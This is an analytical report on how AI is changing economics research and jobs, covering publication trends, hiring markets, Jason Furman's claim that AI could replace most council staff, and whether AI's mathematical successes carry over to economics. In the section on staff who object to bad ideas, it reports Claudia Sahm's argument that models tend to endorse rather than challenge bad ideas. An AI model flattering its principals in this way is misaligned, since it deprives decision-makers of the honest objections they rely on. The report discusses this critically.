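Economists could use AI this much without publishing more. In March 2026 the economist Arin Dube argued that language models had not yet raised NBER working papers or submissions to top journals above their earlier trends. According to a summary titled *Arin Dube Thread*, he thought models could replace research assistants on particular tasks, but that economics had always been short of good ideas, not assistance. Others replied that more papers were appearing on less selective websites, and that capable agents had existed for only three months.

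Faster assistance might not matter much because it speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a paper takes 1,000 hours, including 300 for cleaning data and writing code. If AI does that part ten times faster, the paper takes 730 hours, and an economist can write 37% more papers. Even if that part took no time, the gain would be only 43%, unless AI also sped up the other 700 hours.

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), a blog post from June, describes a similar pattern in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that programmers write more than ten times as many lines of code with AI, but that AI has a much smaller effect on the number of finished releases. Surveys of ordinary work suggest something similar. In his Emory lecture, Goldsmith-Pinkham cited one that found about 40% of American adults used generative AI for work, but only 5% of working hours involved it.

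In June, Goldsmith-Pinkham found no explosion in the number of economics papers. By the end of September, he reported substantial growth in working papers, though it varied by outlet. A friend had just told him that the NBER had released 44 papers, presumably in its weekly batch. The NBER has averaged about 26 a week since 2018, but one week is weak evidence of a trend.

Goldsmith-Pinkham also obtained submission figures from economics and finance conferences and from journal editors, which showed a less dramatic change. Submissions may rise later, as the new working papers reach journals, or economists may be posting drafts they will never submit.

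Economics has not yet seen a surge in submissions like the one at ICLR, a large AI research conference that received about 20,000 submissions in 2026, after annual growth that reached 60%. Submissions there were already growing quickly before coding agents existed, because the field had so many new questions. Goldsmith-Pinkham points out that economists have the new tools but may not have as many new questions, or the data to answer them.

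He also thinks that having to defend a paper in seminars may discourage economists from submitting work they barely understand. Someone interviewed the teams behind ten rejected ICLR papers, and only one team could answer all the questions about its own work. Those ten papers were hardly typical, since the organizers had rejected them without a full review.

### Which economists benefit

A small average effect could also hide large gains for some economists. Tianyu Jiang, a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, and Yuqing Wang examined this in *Equalizing or Polarizing? Generative AI and Research Productivity in Economics*. It is Jiang's job-market paper, the main research that a new PhD shows to employers. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026) reports that Jiang and Wang combined NBER authors' publication records, measures of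 AI-assisted writing in their texts and a survey of 227 academic economists.

Jiang and Wang found only weak evidence that AI had raised the average number of working papers. But greater exposure to AI, which usually means that AI can help with more of someone's work, was associated with a smaller gap in output between economists with and without research assistants, and a larger gap between senior and junior researchers.

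Both changes can happen at once even if nobody loses. In this invented example, the numbers are papers per decade:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senior, with assistants | 12 | 12 |
| Senior, without assistants | 8 | 11 |
| Junior, with assistants | 10 | 10 |
| Junior, without assistants | 6 | 7 |

The average gap between economists with and without assistants falls from four papers to two. The average gap between senior and junior economists rises from two papers to three. Average output rises from nine papers to ten, which would be hard to detect in records that vary a lot from year to year.

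Jiang and Wang's explanation is that AI makes studies easier to carry out, which helps people who have no assistants, but also makes experience more valuable. Junior researchers used AI more heavily than senior ones and were more likely to use agents, so lack of interest among the young can't explain the wider gap between age groups. In their model, the gaps can narrow at first and then widen if AI gets better at conceptual work.

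Their finding on assistants may help explain why Wallsten found such a small fall in the share of papers thanking an assistant. If AI mainly helps economists who never had an assistant, they can produce more without anyone losing a job.

The result on seniority is less certain because a study of social and behavioral scientists, including economists, found something close to the opposite. Those who adopted generative AI published substantially more papers without a decline in quality. The researchers wrote in ProMarket that those who gained most included early-career scholars, people in technical subfields, and people in countries where English is not the main language.

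Differences between the samples may explain some of the disagreement, since a junior economist with an NBER paper is already unusually successful. Researchers also choose whether to use AI. Someone with three nearly finished papers has more reason to pay for ChatGPT than someone with none, and would have published more anyway. Jiang and Wang's exposure measure may avoid part of this problem, but they report associations, and the fields most open to AI could have changed after 2022 for other reasons.

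### The market for new PhDs

Jobs for new economists fell sharply, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025) includes a December 2025 post by John List, an economist at the University of Chicago, summarizing the listings on the American Economic Association's job site.

| Listings | Change from the year before |
|---|---|
| All | −20% |
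| Full-time academic jobs in the US | −33% |
| Academic jobs elsewhere | −13% |
| Nonacademic jobs | −27% |
| US federal government | −71% |

Total listings were 19% lower than during the Covid pandemic. List blamed the fall in federal jobs on the Trump administration's cuts and a government shutdown, and noted that jobs in consulting, research, banking and finance were holding steady.

The AEA's committee on the job market had asked economics departments about their hiring plans that autumn. *Survey of hiring plans of U.S. Economics Departments* (Cawley, Perlman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29.7% of 239 departments were under a hiring freeze. On average, departments expected to hire 0.52 assistant professors, down from 0.69 the year before and 0.81 the year before that. The fall was steepest at departments that train PhDs, which expected to hire 0.66 people each, down from 1.06 a year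 earlier.

Cawley and colleagues ran the survey because of a series of shocks to university finances in 2025. The federal government had raised the tax on large endowments, cut or suspended research grants and reduced its payments towards universities' overheads. Foreign students also had more trouble getting visas. The memo does not mention AI. Only about a third of recipients responded to the survey, and the figures compare plans with actual hires, so the size of the fall is approximate.

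The pattern across employers fits budget cuts better than AI. Federal hiring fell most, just when the government was cutting staff. If AI were replacing new PhDs, listings from consulting firms and banks should have been among the first to fall, because those employers can adopt new software more easily than universities can. However, *The job market for economists, 2026* (2026) quotes a January Wall Street Journal article reporting that private employers had pulled back too. List's figures cover only jobs posted on the AEA's site, and companies can recruit elsewhere.

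All these figures describe the 2025–26 season. Employers made most of that season's decisions before the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 and before the strongest agents were available. The next season would give a clearer test if university budgets recovered but hiring did not. The American Economic Association now updates its graphs of job listings every week, according to its *Committee on the Job Market* page.

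### The market for research assistants

Many research assistants are predoctoral fellows, who work full time for a professor for a year or two. There is little evidence on how many of these jobs exist. Wallsten checked whether authors had started calling their assistants fellows. When he also counted acknowledgments of predoctoral and research fellows, the share of papers crediting an assistant or fellow still fell by 3.6 percentage points from its 2018–2022 level, or by 2.1 points from its 2018–2019 level (p = 0.08). Changing job titles therefore explain little of the decline.

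Studies have reached different conclusions about whether AI has made it harder for young workers in general to find a job. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were not losing their jobs faster, but they took longer to find new ones. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compares recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree, and finds no significant relative increase in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

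The two results are compatible, because many recent graduates work in occupations with little exposure to AI. If predoctoral jobs follow the pattern Kaymak found, professors will keep their current assistants until the contracts end and then hire fewer new ones. Cuts to research grants, which pay for many of these jobs, would also reduce hiring, so a decline alone would not show that AI was the cause.

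## What economists say about their own jobs

Publication and hiring records change slowly, but economists who use AI every day already have opinions about what it will do to their jobs. Someone who has run an office knows which work mattered and which just took up time, and no dataset records that. But only a handful of prominent people took part in the debate of October and November 2026. Most were recalling past experience or making predictions, and none had run an office that replaced its economists with AI.

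### Furman's claim

On October 23 Jason Furman launched Econvitals, a website of charts, briefings and analysis about the US economy. One of its tools rates speeches by Federal Reserve officials by how strongly they favour higher or lower interest rates. Irwin reported that Furman made the site in his spare time, with a lot of help from Claude and a little from research assistants. Analysis on that scale used to take thousands of hours and more than a million dollars.

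In the same interview, Furman imagined running the White House Council of Economic Advisers again. He said that if he had to choose between today's AI systems and 20 staff members who had or were likely to get doctorates, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. The council has a staff of about 35, so this would replace more than half of it.

Many friends and former colleagues objected. In his essay of November 1, Furman regretted picking an example so provocative that it cut off the conversation he had wanted to start. But he also went further, and now thinks that about ten people with AI, 25 fewer than the council had, could do most of what it did while he ran it from mid-2013 to early 2017.

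In those years the council published dozens of reports, on subjects like competition and male employment, and advised on Medicare payments, criminal justice and power-plant emissions. Furman says none of this would have been possible without the staff's ideas and initiative. He expects the remaining ten to spend much of their time talking to economists inside and outside government, to test their ideas and find new ones, while AI does most of the execution.

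Furman is unusually well placed to judge, since he has held both a junior job and the top job at the council and has built AI systems that do similar work. But he is comparing AI with reports that already exist, and he knows which of them were worth writing. A new chair would have to work out which reports are worth writing. Furman may also be too confident about AI's accuracy. He told Irwin that AI output is "completely reliable" if other agents check the facts, yet he posted his own AI-written papers with a warning that nobody had verified them.

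### The argument by task

Furman's argument depends on how people in each job spend their time. AI can do work that someone does at a computer and emails to whoever needs it, but it can't testify to Congress or persuade a reluctant cabinet department.

He compares the council with the National Economic Council (NEC), where he also worked. Both advise the president and hire similar people, but the NEC manages the process of making policy and getting it through Congress.

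| Job | Main tasks | Furman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Junior staff at the Council of Economic Advisers | Analysis, memos, drafts | AI could do 95% of what he did in this job |
| Some senior economists there | Mostly analysis and writing | AI could do much of it |
| Chair of the council | Meetings, briefing the president, testimony, speeches | AI can't do the job |
| Junior staff at the NEC | Running meetings, building coalitions, carrying out policy | Probably safer than many senior economists at the council |

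The other 5% of Furman's first job was tasks like finding a new tie for Joseph Stiglitz, then a member of the Clinton council, who had spilled something on his old one. Some critics replied that AI could replace the chair more easily than the staff. Furman rejects this, arguing that a brilliant analyst can be easier to replace than an average negotiator.

Furman assumes that senior people would guide the AI, so the share of tasks it takes over isn't the same as the share of jobs it replaces. Suppose ten junior economists each work 2,000 hours a year and AI takes over 95% of those hours. The remaining 1,000 hours amount to half a job. But if directing the AI and checking its work takes a fifth of the time it saves, that adds 3,800 hours, bringing the total to 2.4 jobs. That is still a large cut, but much of the remaining work would fall to senior economists, who already spend their days in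 meetings.

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, disputes that the analysis is routine. In a post quoted by Irwin, he says the president's staff want to know how markets will react to a new inflation report, but they care more about how it fits the administration's agenda and the president's trip to Iowa that day. Whoever writes a memo on this has to know what worries people in the White House, and Bernstein thinks AI is bad at reading a room and probably always will be.

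Bernstein's description of the memos fits Furman's account better than it first seems. If the chair attends the meeting and the junior economist doesn't, the chair has to explain the context to somebody and could explain it to a model instead. Bernstein's objection is stronger for staff who attend the meetings or learn what matters from informal conversations with colleagues. His prediction that AI will always lack this skill is less convincing, and he says he is far from an AI expert.

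### Staff who object to bad ideas

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who worked for Furman at the council, made a more basic objection in a Bloomberg column. According to 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, she accuses Furman of putting the council's tasks ahead of its mission. The council exists to give the president objective advice, and she thinks the most important part of that is stopping bad ideas. The Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow often said the most valuable thing he had ever done was to write a memo, as a council staff member in the 1960s, against a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs.

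Sahm writes that AI models tend not to point out bad ideas, whereas people do. The tests on economic theory partly support her, since every model Toda tried at first endorsed Tirole's false proposition. But the astrophysics audit showed that models can also object too much, and anyone can tell a model to look for flaws.

Her stronger argument is that a model would lack the independence of many staff economists. Presidents choose the chair and the other members partly because they share the president's views. Many staff economists are on leave from a university or on loan from another agency, so they lose less by saying no, and in her experience they say it more often. A model has no other job to go back to, and the chair's office writes its instructions and decides which of its objections the president sees.

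Sahm also found that the youngest staff were often the best at noticing that something was wrong, because they hadn't yet absorbed every doctrine of economics. Usually they looked puzzled rather than writing a memo like Arrow's, and a colleague then realized that the project needed rethinking.

One of Sahm's own projects began with a magazine article. Its writer was among the nearly half of Americans who, according to a Federal Reserve survey, couldn't find $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. The president wanted to know how that could still be true in the seventh year of an economic recovery. The staff searched every dataset they could find and wrote several memos but had no good answer. Sahm thinks AI would have sped up the data work but not produced a better answer, because nobody had one for it to learn from.

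She went on to run that survey. Her time at the council and the Federal Reserve also led to the Sahm rule, which signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Her story is good evidence that a hard question can shape a career, but weak evidence of how many people the council needs. Furman would keep about ten people. He too thinks AI is less creative than the best humans.

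Sahm and Furman agree on more than the headlines suggest. Sahm says the council never has enough time to prepare the president's nightly briefing book, and that AI could free up time and act as another check. She still thinks about a mistake she made there, because people take the council's errors for political spin. She also agrees with Furman that having junior staff mind AI systems all day would waste public money and young people's talent. But she sees that as a question of how to design their jobs, and wants to improve the council rather than shrink it.

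### Where senior economists would come from

Furman distinguishes between what AI could replace and what it should. His figure of ten people concerns the council's past output. He says what the council should do in future is a different and more important question, because it raises the issue of whether AI should replace people at all. The answer depends partly on what junior jobs are for. Furman says he wouldn't be the person he is without his first job at the council and the mentorship of Stiglitz and Janet Yellen. Yet 凤凰网 reports that he can't defend keeping a post when AI could do most of the work, and that he accepts this would have eliminated his own first job there.

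Sahm asked where future leaders would come from without junior jobs. In a post quoted by Irwin, she noted that Furman's former staff at the council had founded the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, and run economic policy at the Treasury, among other things. Some of them would probably have done well anyway, because the council picks very promising people. But nobody in the dispute denies that they learned a lot there.

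The work junior economists produce has traditionally covered the cost of this training. To use invented figures, suppose one costs an office $90,000 a year and produces analysis worth $100,000. The office gains $10,000 and the economist learns the trade. If AI can produce the same analysis for $5,000, keeping the economist costs the office $85,000 a year more than using AI. Council staff usually leave after a year or two, so most of the benefit of training them goes to their next employer. Each office then has a reason to leave the training to others, even if they all want experienced economists ten years later.

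Furman also warns that AI could undermine the way people learn the jobs that remain, according to Prime, a Russian news agency summarizing a Bloomberg interview from November. He expects AI to push universities such as Harvard towards more professional training. Students would have to get much better at working with AI and learn where human judgment, creativity and personal skills still matter. This would move some of the cost of training from employers to universities and students, but a course may be a poor substitute for a year in which an economist such as Yellen corrects your drafts.

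It's also unclear how much of the old work people need to do to learn. Someone may need to clean a few datasets by hand to learn what kinds of errors data contain, but probably not fifty. People in the debate have offered many personal stories about this but no measurements. A study could compare young economists who did their early analysis by hand with others who supervised AI, but the results that matter would take years to appear.

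Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, finds it very empowering that, with AI, a senior person with an idea no longer has to depend on anyone. But in what she called science-fiction speculation, she also imagined experts growing old with too few young ones to replace them, until AI supplied the ideas as well. She thinks that could be a disaster and that social policy should deal with it now.

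### Whether cheaper research means fewer economists

Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term and is now chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, reported the opposite of what Furman expects. He says the AI tools he built at two federal offices let them do research better and faster, and demand for their work rose so much that they needed more economists. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal.

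Whether employment rises depends on how many more questions people ask once answers are cheaper. In an invented office, each question takes 200 hours:

| | Questions a year | Hours for each | Full-time economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| With AI, same demand | 100 | 80 | 4 |
| With AI, demand rises to 2.5 times | 250 | 80 | 10 |
| With AI, demand triples | 300 | 80 | 12 |

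Both men could be right about their own offices. If ten people can do the work of 35, demand for the council's work would have to grow 3.5-fold to keep all 35 busy. A large department may well have enough unanswered questions for that kind of growth. But the council's most important reader is the president, who can't read 3.5 times as many memos. The council could make up the difference by writing more public reports or helping other agencies, if Congress paid for it.

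Mulligan's account is more direct evidence than most in the debate, because he describes something that happened. But it is a short post about two offices, without figures for staff or output, and he built the tools himself. The published records don't show a collapse in the use of assistants. Wallsten found only a small fall in acknowledgments of assistants, and *AI and the research assistant* (2026), which covers many more institutions, found that the share of papers crediting an assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026.

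Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned last year that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within a few years. But in May he said that when AI automates 90% of a job, people move to the other 10%, which then expands. He added that this adjustment may not keep up, because AI was improving faster than any earlier technology.

### Gans and Cowen on the whole profession

Joshua Gans, the economist who was puzzled that mathematicians weren't celebrating, expects other professions to face the same shock. The day after OpenAI's October release, he wrote in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths* (Gans 2026) that mathematicians "are just the first" and that nearly every knowledge worker would probably follow within about a year.

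Gans expects most experts to find a role like the one people have in mathematics, where they had already posed the problems and still have to confirm that a proof answers the right question. He isn't predicting that these experts will lose their jobs. He compares their work to writing a letter. A model can now write the letter, but a person still decides what it should be about and whether to send it. Gans calls these decisions the bookends, and thinks they were always the more valuable and enjoyable parts of the task.

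Gans's argument is less comforting for research assistants, because a professor usually handles the start and end of a project and the assistant does the work in between. But he says the change will sometimes open the work to new people. A graduate student with a good question and an AI agent may no longer need a professor's grant, though the student would still have to persuade others to trust the answer.

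Gans also asks why anyone should prove theorems in advance if AI can prove them when somebody needs them. Economists could likewise produce policy studies when they are needed, as Furman did when he had Paperwright study the UK minimum wage in three hours. A government could then commission fewer studies that nobody uses, but critics would have no time to find the mistakes before the government made its decision.

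Gans has written perhaps 40 papers with AI in almost two years, and mentions a professor at the University of Chicago's business school who produced more than 200 this year. He has often wondered what it is all for, and suspects that his output may be a way of coping. Furman told Irwin that any idiot could now write 300 fine, factually correct papers a year. He hopes economists will write better papers instead. He tells students to find something distinctive to contribute, because repackaging data no longer is distinctive, and admits that it can be dispiriting when AI does his work better than he does.

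Tyler Cowen also feels the loss personally. In his September post, he says that much of his status depends on particular ways of economic thinking, and he expects that AI will eventually write better columns and blog posts than he does. He still expects economics to gain enormously, and to explain why, he cites Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who warned that people notice the visible effects of a change and overlook the ones they can't see. In this case, people can easily see economists' lost prestige but not the discoveries that AI has yet to make.

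Bastiat's warning is a good reason not to judge AI only by the jobs it threatens, but it isn't evidence that the hidden benefits are large. Cowen concedes that economists can't foresee most of those benefits today, which makes his prediction hard to test.

He thinks each expert is responsible for adapting, including himself, and notes that he has already had plenty of help in his career. He also thinks mathematicians could give jobs and promotions to people who explain what AI has proved, without waiting for AI companies to act. Economists could do something similar for people who check AI's estimates. But adapting is harder for people without permanent jobs until hiring committees change what they reward.

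### What surveys of economists have asked

It's hard to say how common these views are, because surveys of economists have mostly covered other topics. Economics seems to have no equivalent of the MIT survey, in which young mathematicians answered direct questions about their chances of staying in the field.

Two surveys asked economists about the wider economy, but their answers don't show whether they expect to keep their own jobs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected predictions from 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and the general public. It closed at the end of February 2026, before the mathematical breakthroughs. NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) surveyed 151 members of the National Association for Business Economics between September 3 and 10, the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement. These members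 remained optimistic that AI would raise productivity but had become more concerned about the financial risks of paying for it.

Jiang and Wang, whose study included a survey of academic economists, found that junior researchers use AI more heavily than senior ones, according to EconoTimes. This doesn't show whether junior researchers fear AI.

APPAM, an association of public policy researchers, many of whom are not economists, surveyed its members about the support they wanted from it. Of those who responded, 91% agreed that the profession needs clearer standards for disclosing AI use in research, and 75% said they would find sessions on AI tools useful. These answers may suggest that respondents don't expect AI to replace them soon, but the survey didn't ask about job prospects.

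*Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) uses language models to treat written text as survey answers, so it needs no questionnaire. However, attitudes inferred from text are less certain than answers to a direct question. The paper also dates from June, before most of the year's results in mathematics.

The public debate is also biased toward established economists, including Furman, Gans, Cowen and all those whose replies Irwin collected. They disagree about whether AI should take over the work of research assistants and junior staff, jobs they no longer do themselves.

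## Does the experience of mathematics carry over to economics?

AI succeeded in mathematics because it could produce many possible answers and a computer could easily check them. The argument for expecting economics to be next is that much of it has the same structure, since economists also write proofs and code.

Some people apply similar reasoning to nearly all office work. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a set of slides for a town hall on AI and jobs, Wu (2026) argues that education, complexity and prestige do not protect a job, contrary to the common view. Wu thinks it matters more whether someone can measure the result of a task and learn from the feedback. Mathematics fits this well, because it takes many years to learn but a proof is either valid or not.

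Goldsmith-Pinkham's division of knowledge work, from his Emory lecture, is useful for testing the comparison with mathematics. He separates production (whether we can make the output), verification (whether it is correct) and judgment (whether it was what we wanted). A study of the minimum wage can have flawless code and a convincing design but still be about fast-food jobs when the governor wanted to know about family incomes.

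| | Production | Verification | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problem in mathematics | A proof | Lean, once someone has formalized the problem | Whether the problem was worth solving |
| Economic theory | A model and its proofs | Lean, for the proofs | Whether the assumptions capture the mechanism |
| Effect of a policy | Data, code and a paper | Rerunning the code, and arguing about identification | Whether this effect matters for the decision |
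| Forecast | A number | Waiting to see what happens | Whether to publish it, and for whom |

### How the models found their proofs

AI companies used a lot of trial and error in mathematics. TechSpot reported that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results of October. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents. By August, OpenAI's Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns when loops can cover a network so that each link lies on exactly two of them. According to Markus' Academy, the published prompt put 64 agents to work for at least eight hours, with a supervisor to stop those that were converging.

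The companies could also choose from a huge stock of problems that people had already written down. Many were probably easier than people thought, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, explains that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it and miss an easy solution.

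Economists have fewer problems of this kind. The blog post *do we have an erdos problem* says economics seems the field most ready for AI-assisted theory, because it is the most formalized social science. It suggests that auctions, matching and mechanism design are the closest economists have to Erdős's problems. But most questions in empirical economics don't come in that form. Whether a minimum wage reduces employment depends on the size of the increase, the place and the year, so no single paper can settle the question the way three short formulas settled the Jacobian conjecture.

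Trial and error with an easy-to-run checker can't be the whole explanation, though. Dent reported that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and Leech and colleagues point out that three hours of computing per result rules out a swarm like the one used for Navier–Stokes. Many of the papers also had no formal proof when OpenAI released them. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge, reports formal proofs for 300 of the 719 manuscripts. The 42% in earlier reports is therefore a share of papers rather than of the 372 results, and at release the other 419 papers could be checked only by reading them.

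eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that May's unit distance result came from a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not designed to search through proof strategies. OpenAI researchers who worked on the Olympiad gold medal told Scientific American that they saw surprising gains from letting the model think for hours, when earlier models had thought for minutes.

Easy checking may still have been important. Training on answers a computer can check probably helped, and OpenAI may have used Lean or AI graders during the search without saying so. But this evidence suggests that the models could often reason their way to a proof without a program rejecting thousands of failed attempts.

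This weakens the argument's account of mathematics but makes its prediction about economics more plausible. If the models had depended entirely on a checker, economists would be fairly safe wherever no checker exists, but a general ability to reason is useful for tax policy too. The OpenAI researchers expected future tasks to be more loosely specified and their answers harder to verify, as is the case in much of economics.

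### What a computer can check in economics

Economic theory consists largely of proofs, and so does econometrics, the study of the statistical methods economists use. The method behind Card and Krueger's study of New Jersey is an example. If employment per restaurant in New Jersey and Pennsylvania would have changed by the same amount, c, without the higher minimum wage, and the higher wage adds e in New Jersey, then employment changes by c + e in New Jersey and by c in Pennsylvania. The difference is e, the effect economists want to measure, and Lean could confirm this algebra in a moment.

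Now suppose New Jersey would have changed by c + b, perhaps because its economy was recovering faster. The difference is then e + b. Card and Krueger found a difference of about 2.8 workers per restaurant, which could be an effect of 2.8 with no bias, or no effect and a bias of 2.8. The data give only the sum e + b, so rerunning the code can't separate the two.

Economists usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. This helps, but two states that moved together for a decade can still diverge because a large factory closes in one of them in the same month the policy begins.

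Sometimes the missing evidence is historical. *Performing the Social Sciences* (Ansell 2026) describes an article in the *American Economic Review* by Michela Giorcelli, an economist at UCLA, about a program that sent 1,275 Italian managers to the United States in the early 1950s to learn management techniques. The article reported impressive productivity gains at their firms. Its estimates relied on the claim that unexpected American budget cuts had limited the program to five provinces, which allowed firms that had applied from other provinces to serve as a comparison group. The journal has since retracted the article and published a comment on it by the economist Davide Cantoni.

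An AI agent could rerun every regression in such an article without learning whether budget cuts really determined which provinces were chosen. Checking that requires evidence from the 1950s, which is in archives rather than the replication package, if it survives. An agent could read the archives too, if someone had scanned them, and might do so more patiently than a referee.

Economists have other ways to reduce the problem. In a randomized experiment, researchers know how people ended up in each group because they assigned the groups themselves. Cheap AI labor would also let economists run far more placebo tests and rework old studies that nobody had time to revisit. According to a summary of Goldsmith-Pinkham's essay *Research in the Time of AI*, cheaper replication will probably offset the added danger of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one looks significant).

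Developers could also create exercises with checkable answers, similar to the practice problems of mathematics. A program can generate artificial data in which a policy raises employment by exactly two percentage points, hide the effect behind several biases, and reward a model for recovering it. But the model would learn to find the biases that people thought to program in, and economists are often misled by biases nobody thought of.

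Mathematicians can also refute a false claim faster than economists can. According to Markus' Academy, a claim circulated in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but Thomas Bloom showed that it had only found existing solutions. Economists are still arguing about the minimum wage more than thirty years after Card and Krueger's study.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

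Bloomberg Economics made a different objection in November, according to 凤凰网's *AI抢走了数学家的快乐，经济学家却松了口气* (2026), a Chinese summary of the piece. Mathematics is a closed system that starts from a few axioms, and a theorem stays true however people react to it, but an economic forecast can change the thing it predicts. If AI became the world's best forecaster and predicted a recession, the central bank might cut interest rates, the government might spend more, and the recession might never come. The forecast might instead cause the recession, by making markets crash and shoppers stop spending.

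Even so, accurate forecasting is sometimes possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy will shrink by 1% if nobody does anything. The central bank wants growth of 2%, and for each point by which the published forecast falls short, it cuts rates enough to add half a point of growth. A forecast of −1% falls three points short, so the bank adds 1.5 points, the economy grows by 0.5%, and the forecaster looks wrong despite having understood the economy perfectly. A forecast of 0% falls two points short, so the bank adds one point and growth is 0%, as predicted. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can often find one that will still be correct after they react.

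The panic is harder to deal with. Suppose companies invest as usual if the forecast is for growth, and the economy grows by 2%. If the forecast is for a recession, they cancel their plans and the economy shrinks by 1%. A forecast of either 2% or −1% would then come true if published, so no forecaster, however intelligent, could determine which one is correct. Choosing between them is a policy decision and belongs under judgment.

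Bloomberg's point is a good reason to expect trouble in checking AI forecasts. A model whose warning prevented a recession would score badly, and the United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War on which to test a model. The point is a much weaker reason to think economists' jobs are safe, because human forecasters face the same difficulty whenever people listen to them. It also matters only for forecasts with a large audience, since a bakery's forecast of its own flour costs won't move the price of wheat. And most empirical papers estimate the effects of past events, which publication can't change.

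### Imperfect checking

If no program can certify an economics paper, the obvious substitute is an AI reviewer that is right most of the time. How reliable its approval is depends on the share of papers it receives that are sound. In an invented example, 10% of new papers are sound, and the reviewer passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 papers, it passes 90 of the 100 sound ones and 180 of the 900 flawed ones. Only a third of the 270 papers that pass are sound, even though the reviewer judged 81% of all the papers correctly.

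If half of the 1,000 papers had been sound, 82% of those that passed would have been sound. The same reviewer therefore becomes much less useful if papers become easier to produce and a larger share of them are weak. Lean doesn't have this problem because it accepts practically no invalid proofs. A model can generate a thousand bad proofs for every good one without making the accepted proofs less reliable, provided the formal statements are right.

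Better or additional reviewers can help a great deal:

| Check on the same 1,000 papers (invented inputs) | Sound papers passed | Flawed papers passed | Share of passed papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Two reviewers with unrelated errors, who must both approve | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| Two reviewers who make identical errors | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| One reviewer who passes only 1% of flawed papers | 90 | 9 | 91% |

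The last row may be within reach for some kinds of error, since the best AI checkers were missing few of them by July. It is much further away for identification, where the reviewer often lacks the evidence needed to settle the question.

The two middle rows differ only in whether the reviewers' mistakes are related. Asking two copies of the same model, or two models with similar training, may add very little to asking one. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns that when AI reviews AI-generated claims without enough expert scrutiny, people start to accept claims because they are widely repeated rather than because anyone has verified them.

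Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models how far this could go. Readers ask AI to summarize what most papers say about a question. The answers in careful papers are independent of one another, while the papers that copy an AI's answer are either all right or all wrong. Suppose careful papers are right 80% of the time. If 30 papers in 100 repeat a wrong answer from the AI, 56 of the 100 are still right and the summary is correct. If 40 repeat it, only 48 are right and the summary repeats the AI's error. The summary becomes wrong once more than 37.5% of papers repeat that error.

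The tipping point comes sooner if AI also referees the papers. If the AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with it but only half of those that don't, the tipping point falls to about 17%, because the referee rejects papers that could have corrected it. Kuhle proposes letting the summaries draw on unrefereed preprints, which works as long as the share of AI-written papers stays below the original tipping point.

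### Too many papers for the reviewers

Human reviewers can't simply make up the difference. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if researchers produce k times as many manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time available for each manuscript falls to roughly 1/k. Reviewers were already getting harder to find. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites data from a large submission system where people accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. That decline happened mostly before AI could write a paper.

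In Achim's own model, making research easier can leave people with less verified knowledge. A journal editor can't see directly how good a researcher is, but can see how ambitious a paper is, and ambitious work has been hard for weak researchers to imitate. AI makes it easier to imitate. The editor then has to use more of the reviewers' time on weaker papers, even under the best possible policy. Reviewers find that their time achieves less, so they volunteer less of it, which makes the shortage worse.

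Kuhle's readers, by contrast, check papers by authors with middling reputations, ignore unknown authors and trust famous ones without checking. As writing gets easier, the group of authors whose papers are checked shrinks. In the extreme case, readers check almost nothing and judge papers by the author's name. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, expects readers to fall back on trusted names in the same way in every field where machines can't check the work, and gives this as a reason why mathematics is the first field to look for a way to avoid it.

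These are theoretical models, and neither Achim nor Kuhle measured what has happened in economics. In Achim's model, cheaper production does no harm if editors can observe quality directly, and better checking technology increases verified knowledge. In Kuhle's, readers again consider work by unknown authors if the cost of checking falls by a larger proportion than the cost of writing. A lot therefore depends on whether writing or checking improves faster. The price of checking has fallen very fast, at least for coding errors.

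### The bottleneck calculation

Even if AI's work were always correct, the steps it doesn't do would limit the gain, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-hour paper where AI did only the data cleaning and coding. Suppose AI also does the drafting, and makes 60% of the project ten times faster (both numbers are invented). Those 600 hours shrink to 60, but the other 400 don't change, so the project takes 460 hours and is about 2.2 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 400 hours and be only 2.5 times faster.

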